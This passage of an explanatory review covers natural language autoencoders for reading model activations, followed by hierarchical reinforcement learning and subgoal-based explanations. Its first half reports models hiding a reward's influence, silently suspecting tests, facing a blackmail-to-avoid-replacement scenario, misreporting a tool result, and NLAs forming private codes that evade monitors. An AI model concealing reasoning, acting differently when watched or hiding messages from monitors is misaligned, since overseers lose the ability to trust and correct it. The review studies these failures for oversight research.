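Researchers can also use an NLA to intervene on a model, because the reconstructor turns edited text into a new activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but gave it a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers. With that prompt, the model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas without it the model always gave an odd one. The NLA's explanations did mention the reward, especially at the bracket that closed the formula.

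The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at that bracket and computed the difference between the two reconstructions:

Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

They averaged Δ over five explanations and steered the model at that one token by replacing its activation a with

a + α‖a‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. Odd answers became much more common, and steering with a random vector had less effect. The model still always answered with a number.

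The activation at the bracket probably carries information about the reward that affects the choice. The edit can't have worked just by making an inserted word more likely, as a similar edit that changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" might have, because the answers were numbers and the edit didn't mention any. But the behaviour was fragile. Changing the size of the reward greatly changed how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers had difficulty reproducing the experiment through the public version of Opus 4.6.

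Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the explanation captures a belief the model holds before it chooses a number. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue for a weaker reading. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt that penalised even numbers. The steering would have the same effect whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

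### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers put models in simulated situations to see whether they behave safely, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently in real use. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. It didn't, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion that it was being tested. But an NLA explanation contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

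To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a grader read the explanation for each. If any of the 50 referred to a test, they counted the whole transcript as showing awareness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some of the results:

| Setting | Transcripts showing awareness |
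|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real use of Claude.ai | under 1% |

In the destructive coding test, the model never mentioned its suspicion in writing. A transcript counts as aware if even one of its 50 explanations is flagged, so if the grader wrongly flagged just 1% of explanations at random, about 39% of all transcripts would count as aware. The low figure for real use is therefore an important check on such errors.

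No one can observe whether the model suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether the NLA measure changed in the expected direction. Steering the model with a vector for "being tested" raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering the opposite way lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. The measure stayed the same or fell on all eleven, though several of the differences could have been noise.

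Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. They object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to these changes just as a belief about being tested would. The steering result is somewhat harder to explain this way, because the vector came from a prompt that explicitly told the model it was being tested. But the result shows only that the verbalizer can detect such a representation when researchers add one.

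The percentages also don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only to compare one evaluation or condition with another. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote about being tested, because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant sentence and even explanations of tokens next to it didn't mention a test.

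### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that the reconstruction loss tests whether an explanation identifies an activation, but not whether it correctly describes what the activation does. They imagine an explanation with two parts, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. An auditor cares about the second part, which could be false without making the reconstruction any worse.

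Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this point. Let π be any reversible rewriting of explanations, such as swapping "reward" and "penalty" wherever they occur. Suppose a new verbalizer writes π(z) instead of z, and a new reconstructor AR′ undoes the swap before doing its usual work. Then

AR′(π(z)) = AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z)

The swap leaves every reconstruction and the FVE unchanged, but a human reader would now conclude that the model expects a penalty when it expects a reward. So no reconstruction score can show that the explanations are true. In practice, the warm start and the penalty for drifting from it discourage such swaps, so the explanations' credibility depends in large part on Claude's original guesses.

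An experiment that Denamganaï cites shows how much those guesses matter. Researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had a normal warm start, and for the other they asked Claude to write false statements about each text. At the end, Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of each NLA's claims about new texts were plausible, meaning true of the text:

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims |
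|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning did not make the normal NLA more truthful either, since 21% of its claims were already plausible after the warm start.

Even the normal NLA was much less accurate here than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, so the figures may not apply to larger models. Claude's false statements also usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a third NLA, trained only on the passage about the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. A few correct words may therefore account for most of the reconstruction, which would explain why everything else could be false.

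*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found something similar by changing claims one at a time. In another NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, replacing a specific claim with a false alternative made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims tested. The true share is probably higher, because the test misses some claims that matter. Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to rely on false wording as a private code. A separately trained reconstructor mostly didn't respond to that wording, so comparing the two reconstructors is a way to detect codes that paraphrasing might miss.

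Denamganaï found that the explanations were good enough to identify a conversation but not to determine exactly what had happened in it. Various automated monitors had to pick the true description of a conversation from a set, with scores scaled from 0% for shuffled evidence to 100% for a perfect ranking. When the wrong descriptions came from other conversations, the monitors scored 58–74% for Qwen2.5-7B. When the wrong descriptions differed from the true one only in a detail or two, a language model reading the explanations scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. That model scored 92–100% when it read the conversation itself.

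### Does the verbalizer only rewrite the input?

A true explanation may still be useless if it only repeats the text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) calls this text inversion. An oracle is trained mostly to predict tokens near an activation, so it can answer a question by recovering and paraphrasing the nearby text. Because the oracle is also a capable language model, it can make inferences from that text, and an auditor might mistake these for something the original model had represented.

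The paper makes this criticism of activation oracles, but it plausibly applies to NLAs too, since their warm start uses summaries of the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations sometimes quote whole sentences from the input. The verbalizer can't copy everything, because many inputs are longer than the longest explanation it can write, but most of an explanation could still be paraphrase.

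Experiments with identical inputs show that the explanations also reflect information in the activations that isn't in the text. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used copies of four open models, with each copy fine-tuned to conceal one secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They gave the copies of each model the same prompts, none of which contained the secret words. At tokens where the text was identical, the explanations named the copy's own secret word 12–25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time.

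Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave NLAs activations that no single text had produced. They combined the activations of three words, as in "king" − "man" + "woman", and checked whether the NLA's explanation mentioned the word that completes the analogy, here "queen". It did so 80–87% of the time, and it almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The rate was still 77–82% for analogies where the NLA never mentioned the answer when given the third word's activation alone.

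These experiments are strong evidence that verbalizers read the activation. They are weaker evidence that verbalizers can explain a model's reasoning, because the verbalizers only had to identify a concept in the activation, such as a secret word or the answer to an analogy, rather than explain why the model acted. Denamganaï also tested whether NLA explanations would show that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

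### Checking and improving the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat explanations as hypotheses to check against other evidence. In one case, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on it. An attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the output, also showed a feature for numbers ending in 91 before the model used the tool. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and the researchers then found faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

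In both cases the explanation was useful because it showed people where to look. Šekrst and Geld reply that auditors lack this kind of confirmation where they need it most, because when an ordinary model suspects a test or conceals a goal, there is no record to compare with the explanation. They recommend separating the parts of an explanation that identify a state from those that describe its role, and testing the role descriptions by intervention. Researchers can already do this with the method from the reward experiment, in which they edit the claim, reconstruct both versions, steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies.

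Other checks use only the NLA itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens. On average, deleting a true claim also harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this measure was too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true. Šekrst and Geld point out that among the false claims, deleting those related to the text harmed reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. The reconstructor may therefore respond to how closely a claim relates to the subject, in which case deleting true claims would do more harm simply because they are usually the most closely related. Recurrence isn't conclusive either, since a verbalizer could make the same mistake at several tokens.

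Training can also target false claims directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, then added 50 steps in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear loss was that the NLAs became worse at detecting concepts the researchers had injected into the activations.

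Bazzani and Mossing had to limit the additional reward to a brief period, because when they used it throughout training, the NLAs avoided errors by becoming vague. For a text about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA had invented references to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the reward throughout described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is correct but much less specific. The judge also ignored claims about the model's inner state, because it could check only the text and its likely continuations. Better accuracy on checkable claims may make claims about the inner state more trustworthy, but the training doesn't ensure it.

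Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer the activations from 28 layers and a weighted average of those from earlier tokens. Together with the brief supervision, this improved most of their test scores. One group of tests covered facts about a text's author or origin, such as the writer's native language. Qwen3-8B usually guessed these facts better from an ordinary NLA's explanations than from the text itself, so the explanations can reveal information that a model holds but doesn't report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the advantage may disappear for a stronger reader.

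More training didn't always help. Every score rose sharply during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words, but they got worse at identifying when a book was written and at describing how the model had solved a maths problem. Reconstruction improved throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may have replaced information useful to an auditor with information more useful to the reconstructor.

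Results on their test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stopped improving after the first 100 steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. The information may not be in the activations they used. They cite a study by Karvonen and others in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

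## How does hierarchical reinforcement learning work?

A concept can explain a single output, but an agent acts over many steps, and people tend to explain its behaviour by its goals. Hierarchical reinforcement learning builds skills or subgoals into the agent, much as a concept bottleneck model builds in concepts. One part of the agent makes occasional decisions such as "fetch the key", and another part chooses the individual movements. Researchers developed this design to help agents learn long tasks. Only some versions produce subgoals that a person could recognise.

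### Why rare rewards make learning hard

A flat agent, meaning one without a hierarchy, chooses every action separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone whose controller acts every 0.03 seconds, so a 30-second flight takes 1,000 decisions. If the only reward comes at the end, the agent has to reach it by chance before it can learn from it.

Even a short task can be difficult to complete by acting at random. Suppose the maze agent has four possible actions, and only one sequence of seven actions gets the key and opens the door. An agent that acts at random will find that sequence about once in 4⁷ = 16,384 attempts. If the agent already had two skills, "fetch the key" and "open the door", and chose between them at random, it would get the order right once in four attempts.

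The agent must also work out which of its earlier actions led to the reward. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves this estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. If all estimates start at zero, the first success changes only the estimate for the last action. The next success along the same route changes the estimate for the action before that, so the estimate for the first action on a seven-step route to the door doesn't change until the seventh success. If the agent follows the route using the two skills instead, the estimate for the first skill changes on the second success.

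### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave skills of this kind a precise definition. An option has three parts:

- **A start set:** the states in which the agent may begin the option.
- **A policy:** the rule for choosing actions while the option runs.
- **An ending rule, β:** the probability, for each state, that the option stops there.

For "fetch the key", the start set contains every state in which the agent doesn't have the key. Following the option's policy, the agent goes to the key and picks it up. β is 0 until the agent holds the key and 1 once it does. A separate policy chooses among the options. In the simplest arrangement, the agent follows an option until it ends and then chooses again. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so the agent can mix actions with longer options.

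Suppose the agent begins option o in state s, and the option ends k steps later in state s′. If the agent always chooses the best option afterwards, the value of o is

Q(s, o) = average of [r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)]

where V(s′) is the highest Q(s′, o′) of any option available in s′. The average covers everything that chance affects, including how long the option takes. V(s′) has the discount γᵏ because k steps have passed by then.

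Take a discount factor of 0.9. Fetching the key takes four steps and opening the door takes three more. To keep the example short, the agent gets a reward of 1 on the last of these steps instead of at the goal tile. Once the agent has the key,

Q("open the door") = 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 1 = 0.81

and at the start,

Q("fetch the key") = 0 + 0.9⁴ × 0.81 ≈ 0.53

A flat agent on the same route receives the reward on its seventh step, so its return is also 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. Options therefore group the steps without changing the route's return. If the agent discounted once per option, an eight-step detour to the key would look as good as the four-step route. Discounting once per step gives the detour a return of only 0.9⁸ × 0.81 ≈ 0.35.

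Q-learning needs only a small change to work with options. When an option ends, the agent updates

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏV(s′) − Q(s, o)]

where r is the discounted reward collected along the way and α sets the size of the update.

Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the benefits of options in a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. Each room had two options, one for reaching each exit. They computed the value of every state in repeated sweeps, updating each state's value from the values of the states it can lead to. Accurate values spread from the goal by only one cell per sweep with single actions, but they spread room by room with the hallway options, and every state had an accurate value after two sweeps.

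The goal in that test was a hallway, which suited the options. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not fully solve the task. Adding single actions fixed this, and the values were close to correct everywhere by the fourth sweep. In trial-and-error learning, the options helped agents reach either goal much sooner, even in the first episode. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent with only hallway options eventually did worse than the others. Options can speed up learning, but they cannot raise the highest achievable return, because an agent that uses only single actions can in principle always match the best hierarchical one.

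An agent that always finishes its options can also behave oddly. If someone opens the door while the agent is on its way to the key, it will fetch the key anyway. Sutton and colleagues proposed that the agent compare, at every step, the value of continuing its option with the value of choosing again, and switch if choosing again is better. With fixed options, this never lowers the expected return. So whether an agent abandons a pointless subgoal can depend on this design choice as well as on what it has learned about doors.

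### What passes between the levels

With options, the upper level selects one from a set. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) surveys other designs, in which the upper level passes down something different. In feudal reinforcement learning, which Dayan and Hinton introduced in 1993, the upper level is a "manager" that sets a subgoal, and the lower level is a "worker" that earns an internal reward for reaching it. The manager receives only a simplified description of the state and doesn't specify how to reach the subgoal. In the original design, the worker ignores the reward from the environment, so it would learn to fetch a key whether or not the key was useful.

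Two later systems use neural networks for both levels. In FeUdal Networks (2017), the manager outputs a direction in a learned space of representations. The worker's reward is the cosine similarity between this direction and the actual change, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are at right angles. In HIRO (2018), the subgoal g is a desired change in the state itself, and the worker's reward is

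−‖s + g − s′‖

which is the distance between the target and the new state, with a minus sign. Suppose the agent is at position (2, 3) and the subgoal is (3, 0), meaning three squares to the right. If both methods used these coordinates, one step would earn:

| Step | New position | Cosine reward | HIRO reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (3, 3) | 1 | −2 |
| Up | (2, 4) | 0 | −3.2 |

A person can read this HIRO subgoal directly because its coordinates have a known meaning. A FeUdal Networks subgoal is harder to read because someone would have to work out what its direction represents, as with an unlabelled direction in any other network.

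Training both levels at once also makes old records misleading. For example, the manager might ask for "three squares right" early in training, and the unskilled worker might go up instead. From the stored record, the manager would learn that this subgoal leads upwards, which becomes false as the worker improves. HIRO therefore replaces the subgoal in old records with the one most likely to make the current worker take the recorded actions, which here would be something like "up".

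MAXQ, which Dietterich developed in the late 1990s, has the designer specify a hierarchy of subtasks and splits the value of each one in two:

q(s, i) = vᵢ(s) + c(s, i)

Here vᵢ(s) is the reward the agent expects while it carries out subtask i, and c(s, i) is the reward it expects afterwards, until the larger task ends. For example, suppose every step gives a reward of −0.1 and opening the door gives 1, without discounting. Fetching the key takes four steps, so v = −0.4. The rest of the task takes three steps and opens the door, so c = −0.3 + 1 = 0.7, and the total is 0.3. The split shows that fetching the key is worthwhile only because of what comes later. It also means the agent has less to learn, because v for the key doesn't depend on what lies behind the door and can be reused when that changes.

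The option-critic (2017) dispenses with subgoals. The designer sets only the number of options, and the agent learns their policies and ending rules from the environment's reward. To see how it learns when to stop, let q be the value of continuing with the current option in a new state, and v the value of choosing again there. If the option ends with probability β, the value of arriving in that state is

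(1 − β)q + βv = q − β(q − v)

If q is 0.6 and v is 0.75, raising β from 0 to 1 increases this value from 0.6 to 0.75, so training makes the option more likely to end there. According to Klissarov and colleagues, the learned ending rules in early experiments highlighted places such as doorways. But the options are only numbered, so an observer has to guess what each one is for.

### Where subgoals come from

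If the designer doesn't supply subgoals, the agent has to discover them. Many methods look for bottlenecks, which are states that an agent must pass through to reach a new part of the environment. One early approach compares successful and failed attempts and selects states that are common in the successes and rare in the failures. This approach would identify having the key as a subgoal, but only after the agent had solved the maze several times.

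Another approach represents the environment as a graph, linking states that are one step apart, and finds the states that lie on the largest number of shortest paths. Suppose a doorway cell connects two rooms of ten cells each. Of the 190 pairs of cells in the rooms, 100 have one cell in each room. The doorway lies on the shortest path for all 100, while a cell in a far corner lies on hardly any shortest paths.

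Such graphs become impractical when the states are images, so newer methods use neural networks to approximate the graph's structure. A bottleneck is also a complete state, including irrelevant details such as the colour of the walls. Klissarov and colleagues describe a 2026 agent by Bagaria and others that addresses the problem of irrelevant details. When the agent encounters a highly novel image, it identifies the visual features that make the image novel and trains a classifier on those features alone. This classifier becomes the subgoal. It is close to a concept because it can apply to many states, although nobody has named it.

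Skill chaining works backwards from the goal. The agent first learns an option that reaches the goal from nearby, and learns which states the option succeeds from. Those states become the subgoal of the next option, and the chain grows until it reaches the starting position. The method needs demonstrations or a separate way to explore, because the agent must reach the goal before it can learn the first option.

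Other methods need no task reward and instead look for skills that differ from one another. In *Diversity is All You Need*, a method from 2019, a second network looks at the current state s and guesses which skill z the agent is using. The skill's reward is

log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q(z | s) is the probability the network gives to the correct skill and p(z) is the probability of choosing that skill in the first place. With four equally likely skills, a state that lets the network identify the skill with 90% confidence earns log(0.9/0.25) ≈ 1.28. A state that gives no clue earns 0. This teaches skills that are easy to tell apart, but standing in a corner can score as well as fetching the key. Later work also found that the skills could have unpredictable effects or cover only a small area.

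Demonstrations bring in human knowledge, but a recording of someone solving the maze doesn't mark where one subtask ends and the next begins. Some methods train a network to divide recordings into segments and give each segment a code from which a second network can reproduce the actions. This can fail if a single code covers everything or every action gets its own segment. LOVE adds a penalty for using many segments and many different codes. Relay policy learning doesn't need to find boundaries because it treats later states in the recording as goals. The lower level learns to reach states up to 30 steps ahead, and the upper level learns to choose these states as subgoals on the way to targets up to 260 steps away. The subgoals can therefore be any states the demonstrator passed through, including ones that don't matter to the task.

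Language models can supply subgoals that already have names. MaestroMotif (2025) does this for NetHack, a complex dungeon game. It starts with a written description of each skill. A language model then compares pairs of game observations and judges which one better fits the description. From these judgments, the method learns a reward function r for the skill, using the formula

P(first observation preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

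where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two observations. If they are 2 and 1, the first should win about 73% of the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy for each skill on its reward. The language model also writes code that determines when each skill may start and end, and more code that combines the skills for a new task.

Here the description comes before the behaviour, as in a concept bottleneck model, and it can be wrong in a similar way. A policy can earn a high reward through behaviour that doesn't fit the description, just as a score for "leg colour" can depend on the head. Klissarov and colleagues nevertheless call language descriptions the most common way to define skills in agents built on language models.

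### How a hierarchy can collapse

Agents that learn options from the task reward alone often lose their hierarchy, either because every option shrinks to a single step or because one option takes over and runs throughout every episode. "The Option-Critic Architecture" reports this behaviour and explains that single actions are enough to solve any task. The reward therefore does not favour keeping several long options.

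The ending rule explains the shrinking. If the upper level always picks the best option, v is the highest of the available values, so q − v is never positive. Ending an option then never lowers the value and sometimes raises it, so training pushes β upwards. The usual remedy, called a deliberation cost, adds a constant to q − v so that an option ends only if switching brings a large enough gain. In the earlier example, q − v was −0.15. Adding 0.1 gives −0.05, so the option still tends to end, but adding 0.2 gives 0.05, so it tends to continue. Someone has to choose this constant for each environment, and Klissarov and colleagues describe a more general solution as an open problem.

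Collapse can harm an explanation more than it harms performance. An agent that follows option 3 at every step may still earn a high return, but knowing that it is following option 3 would not help an observer predict what it will do next.

Even when options don't collapse, they can also divide behaviour too coarsely or too finely. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wibault, Gorceix et al., 2026) argues that some methods discard distinctions the agent needs to act optimally, while others keep unnecessary ones. If only the red key fits the door, an option for fetching any key is too coarse. Having a separate option for every route to the red key still shortens the task, but the upper level must learn about each one separately. To address this, the paper uses an encoder that defines the options and learns from the value functions of both levels. The lower level uses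 the option as its goal, which encourages the encoder to keep the distinctions that matter for control.

### Why hierarchy helps

Hierarchical agents have solved tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress, but this doesn't show which part of the design was responsible. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) investigated this with a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk through a maze or push blocks out of the way or to a target. A hierarchy might make good behaviour easier to learn, or it might help the agent find it in the first place.

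To separate these explanations, they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. The shadow agent took 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. If subgoals made learning easier, it should have fallen behind despite having this data. Instead, it performed about as well as HIRO on three of the four tasks and slightly worse on the other. To do this, it needed updates that added up the rewards from several steps, which spread value backward faster than ordinary Q-learning does. But a flat agent that used these updates without HIRO's experience made almost no progress.

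Nachum and colleagues then gave flat agents better ways to explore. One method alternated between a policy trained on the task and a policy trained to reach random positions. The other trained five policies on the task and regularly picked one at random. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Both usually worked much better when the agent kept the same policy for several steps instead of choosing again at every step.

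A random walk shows why persistence helps exploration. An agent that moves left or right at random for 100 steps typically ends up about √100 = 10 squares from where it started. If it chooses a new direction only every ten steps, it makes ten moves of ten squares and typically ends up about 10 × √10 ≈ 32 squares away. An agent that commits to subgoals explores in a similar way, even if the subgoals are poorly chosen.

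This is strong evidence that exploration explained most of the advantage on these tasks. An agent's success at a long task is also weak evidence that subgoals guide it, because the shadow agent succeeded without any built-in ones. Whether a flat network can develop its own subgoals is a separate question. The experiments covered only four related tasks, and only hierarchies that chose a new subgoal or option at fixed intervals. They also didn't test whether an agent could reuse its skills on new tasks.

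Hierarchy may help most when skills are reused. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving a single task directly, so the effort is easier to justify if many tasks share the skills. MaestroMotif offers some support for this, since it recombined its skills for new NetHack tasks without further training and did much better than agents trained specifically on each task. But it also drew on a language model's knowledge of the game, so its results can't be attributed to the hierarchy alone.

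## Do an agent's subgoals explain its behaviour to people?

Of the 20 works on hierarchical policies in his survey, Saulières counts only 12 that aim to make the policy interpretable, even though an agent's built-in subgoals seem to explain its behaviour. Anyone who wonders why the agent turned left can look up the subgoal it was pursuing. Some of the 12 systems name their subgoals in words or symbols, and others estimate the chance of completing each subtask. Researchers can also summarise a finished policy as a series of steps, even if the agent has no hierarchy.

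### Subgoals in words and symbols

*Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) uses sentences as subgoals. A simulated agent pushes coloured objects into a target arrangement, such as a row ordered by colour, and gets a reward only when the whole arrangement is right. The manager (the upper level) picks an instruction from a list of 80, or 240 in more varied scenes, and the worker (the lower level) then makes five pushes. Each instruction describes a situation, such as a cyan ball behind a green sphere. A program checks whether the description is true, and the worker gets a reward when a push makes it true.

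An observer therefore gets a readable instruction every five pushes. Jiang and colleagues argue that this makes failures easier to diagnose, but they measured the agent's performance and did not test this claim with people. Their agent learned all three main tasks, while a flat agent learned two and HIRO and the option-critic learned none. The comparison favours the new method because the others had no program to check which descriptions were true.

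The worker handled some words better than others. In one test, Jiang and colleagues trained it only on instructions without "red" in the first half of the sentence. It completed about 20 instructions of that kind in 100 steps, but only about 8 when "red" appeared in the first half. Even 8 is far better than chance, so the worker had partly learned how words combine. But a person would expect "push the red ball" to predict what happens next as reliably as "push the blue ball", and for this worker it was less reliable.

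*Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Xiong and Socher, 2017) describes a Minecraft agent given 24 tasks with two-word names, such as "Find blue" and "Stack red". The agent learns the simple tasks first and uses them as steps in harder ones. For "Stack blue", its plan might be "Get blue", "Find blue", "Put blue". At each step, the agent either gives an instruction to a policy it has already learned or takes an action directly, so some of its behaviour has no name other than the action's.

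The user sees a tree of instructions and actions. In one example, "Find" appears twice in a row because the agent had not reached the block the first time. Shu and colleagues measured how quickly the agent learned and how often it succeeded (95.5% of the time for stacking). They showed sample plans as evidence of interpretability but did not test whether people understood them.

SDRL uses symbols instead of words. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested it on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the first room, the player has to climb down ladders, fetch a key and return to open a door, which takes more than 200 actions. Experts described the room with six locations and rules for moving between them. A planning program uses the rules to produce a sequence of subtasks, such as "from the lower left ladder to the key", and a neural network learns the movements for each one.

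The system tracks each subtask's success rate over the previous 100 attempts. If the rate is below 90%, the planner receives a large penalty for using the subtask and soon tries to plan a different route. The networks learned 10 of the 13 possible subtasks, and the final plan used seven. A user can read this plan and see from a chart which subtasks the agent has mastered. Lyu and colleagues call interpretability "a qualitative metric" and offer these charts as evidence of it, again without testing any users.

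### Chances of success

Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, explain actions by how often they led to success. Their agent steers a spaceship through a grid of 100 squares. The designers divided the task into three subtasks: leave a corner surrounded by black holes, collect a shield, and fly into a wormhole. For each subtask, the method counts how often the agent took action a in state s during training, and how many of those times belonged to an attempt that reached the subtask's goal:

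P(s, a) = (times in successful attempts) / (all times)

If the agent moved down from a square 200 times, and 120 of those moves came in successful attempts, then P, the estimated probability of success, is 0.6. If a user asks why the agent didn't go left, the answer, generated from a template, is that going left would have given it a 25% chance of escaping the black holes, compared with 60% for going down.

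These percentages describe the agent's training, including its random exploration. Going down scored only 60% because the agent sometimes flew into a black hole on the next move. The ship always moves as directed, so a trained agent that keeps to the best route will escape every time. A user who takes the 60% as the trained agent's chance of success will underestimate it.

Muñoz and colleagues average the three tables to explain the task as a whole. This is hard to justify, because the same square means different things before and after the agent has the shield. Suppose that moving down from a square beside the shield scores 0% for escaping the corner, 100% for collecting the shield and 40% for reaching the wormhole. The average is 47%, which is not the probability of any event in the task. The average also can't explain why the agent collects the shield, since the designers chose that subtask.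 Muñoz and colleagues present the answers as suitable for people who know nothing about machine learning, but didn't test them with any such people.

### Summaries of a finished policy

An agent's behaviour can be summarised even if the agent never had subgoals. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) turns a trained policy into an abstract policy graph. Each node is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action, and each arrow shows the probability of moving from one group to another.

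The method starts with one group per action and splits the groups using yes-or-no features of the state. The importance of a feature within a group is

importance = (v₀ − v₁) × √(p₀p₁)

where v₀ and v₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are their shares of the group. Take the maze states in which the agent turns left. If half of them include having the key, and their average value is 0.8 compared with 0.5 for the rest, the importance is (0.5 − 0.8) × 0.5 = −0.15. If the threshold is 0.1, the method splits the group into "turns left without the key" and "turns left with the key". It stops when no feature in any group exceeds the threshold, ignoring the sign.

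Topin and Veloso tested this on an artificial factory task in which the agent makes items out of other items. One node in a sample graph covers every state in which the agent has items 2 and 3, and the agent's action there is to make item 1. A supervisor could check this against the recipe. With 15 items, the method correctly identified the important features over 93% of the time after seeing 10% of the states, and 98.7% of the time after seeing 80%. The graphs also grew more slowly than the number of items, even though each new item doubles the number of states.

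All these measurements concern the graph. Topin and Veloso were still running a user study when they published, and *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that their evidence for interpretability was computational. The method also needs features that already have names. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar method that learns its own states from a network's memory, and notes that those states are hard to interpret.

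The splits are based on the value of a state, which can differ from the agent's reason for an action. For example, being close to the goal raises a state's value even if the agent would also have turned left from farther away.

*Are We On The Same Page?* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2020) tested explanations with people, though the explanations were of a robot's plan rather than a trained flat policy. Participants imagined that they were trapped in an office building after an earthquake. A robot guided them out and explained why its route differed from the one they would expect. The new method started with a general explanation, such as "the power is out", and added details, such as broken glass or a fire, only where needed. After each explanation, participants worked out the robot's next action.

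| Method | Explanations per scenario | Accuracy | Actions that seemed questionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General first, details if needed | 4.3 | 94.4% | 3.2 |
| Details spread over the route | 9.3 | 86.6% | 4.7 |
| All details, in a helpful order | 9.0 | 77.5% | 7.2 |

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama recruited 68 people and used the answers of 54, after removing those who failed a check or took too long. The researchers had inserted three questionable actions among 36, so the first group's count was almost exactly right, although people may not have picked the right three. Participants also reported the lowest mental workload with the new method.

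The result supports giving people a general explanation before the details. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the general level, which the paper calls "intent", consisted of facts about the building. "The power is out" explains why the robot avoids the lift without mentioning the robot's goal. The lack of user studies in the other work was common at the time. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier survey which found that most methods in the field disregard the human side of explanation.

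### When the subgoal and the behaviour differ

Many learned subgoals are vectors that nobody can read. Even a readable subgoal may not explain what the agent does, because the worker may fail to reach it, reach it in an unexpected way or behave the same whatever the subgoal is.

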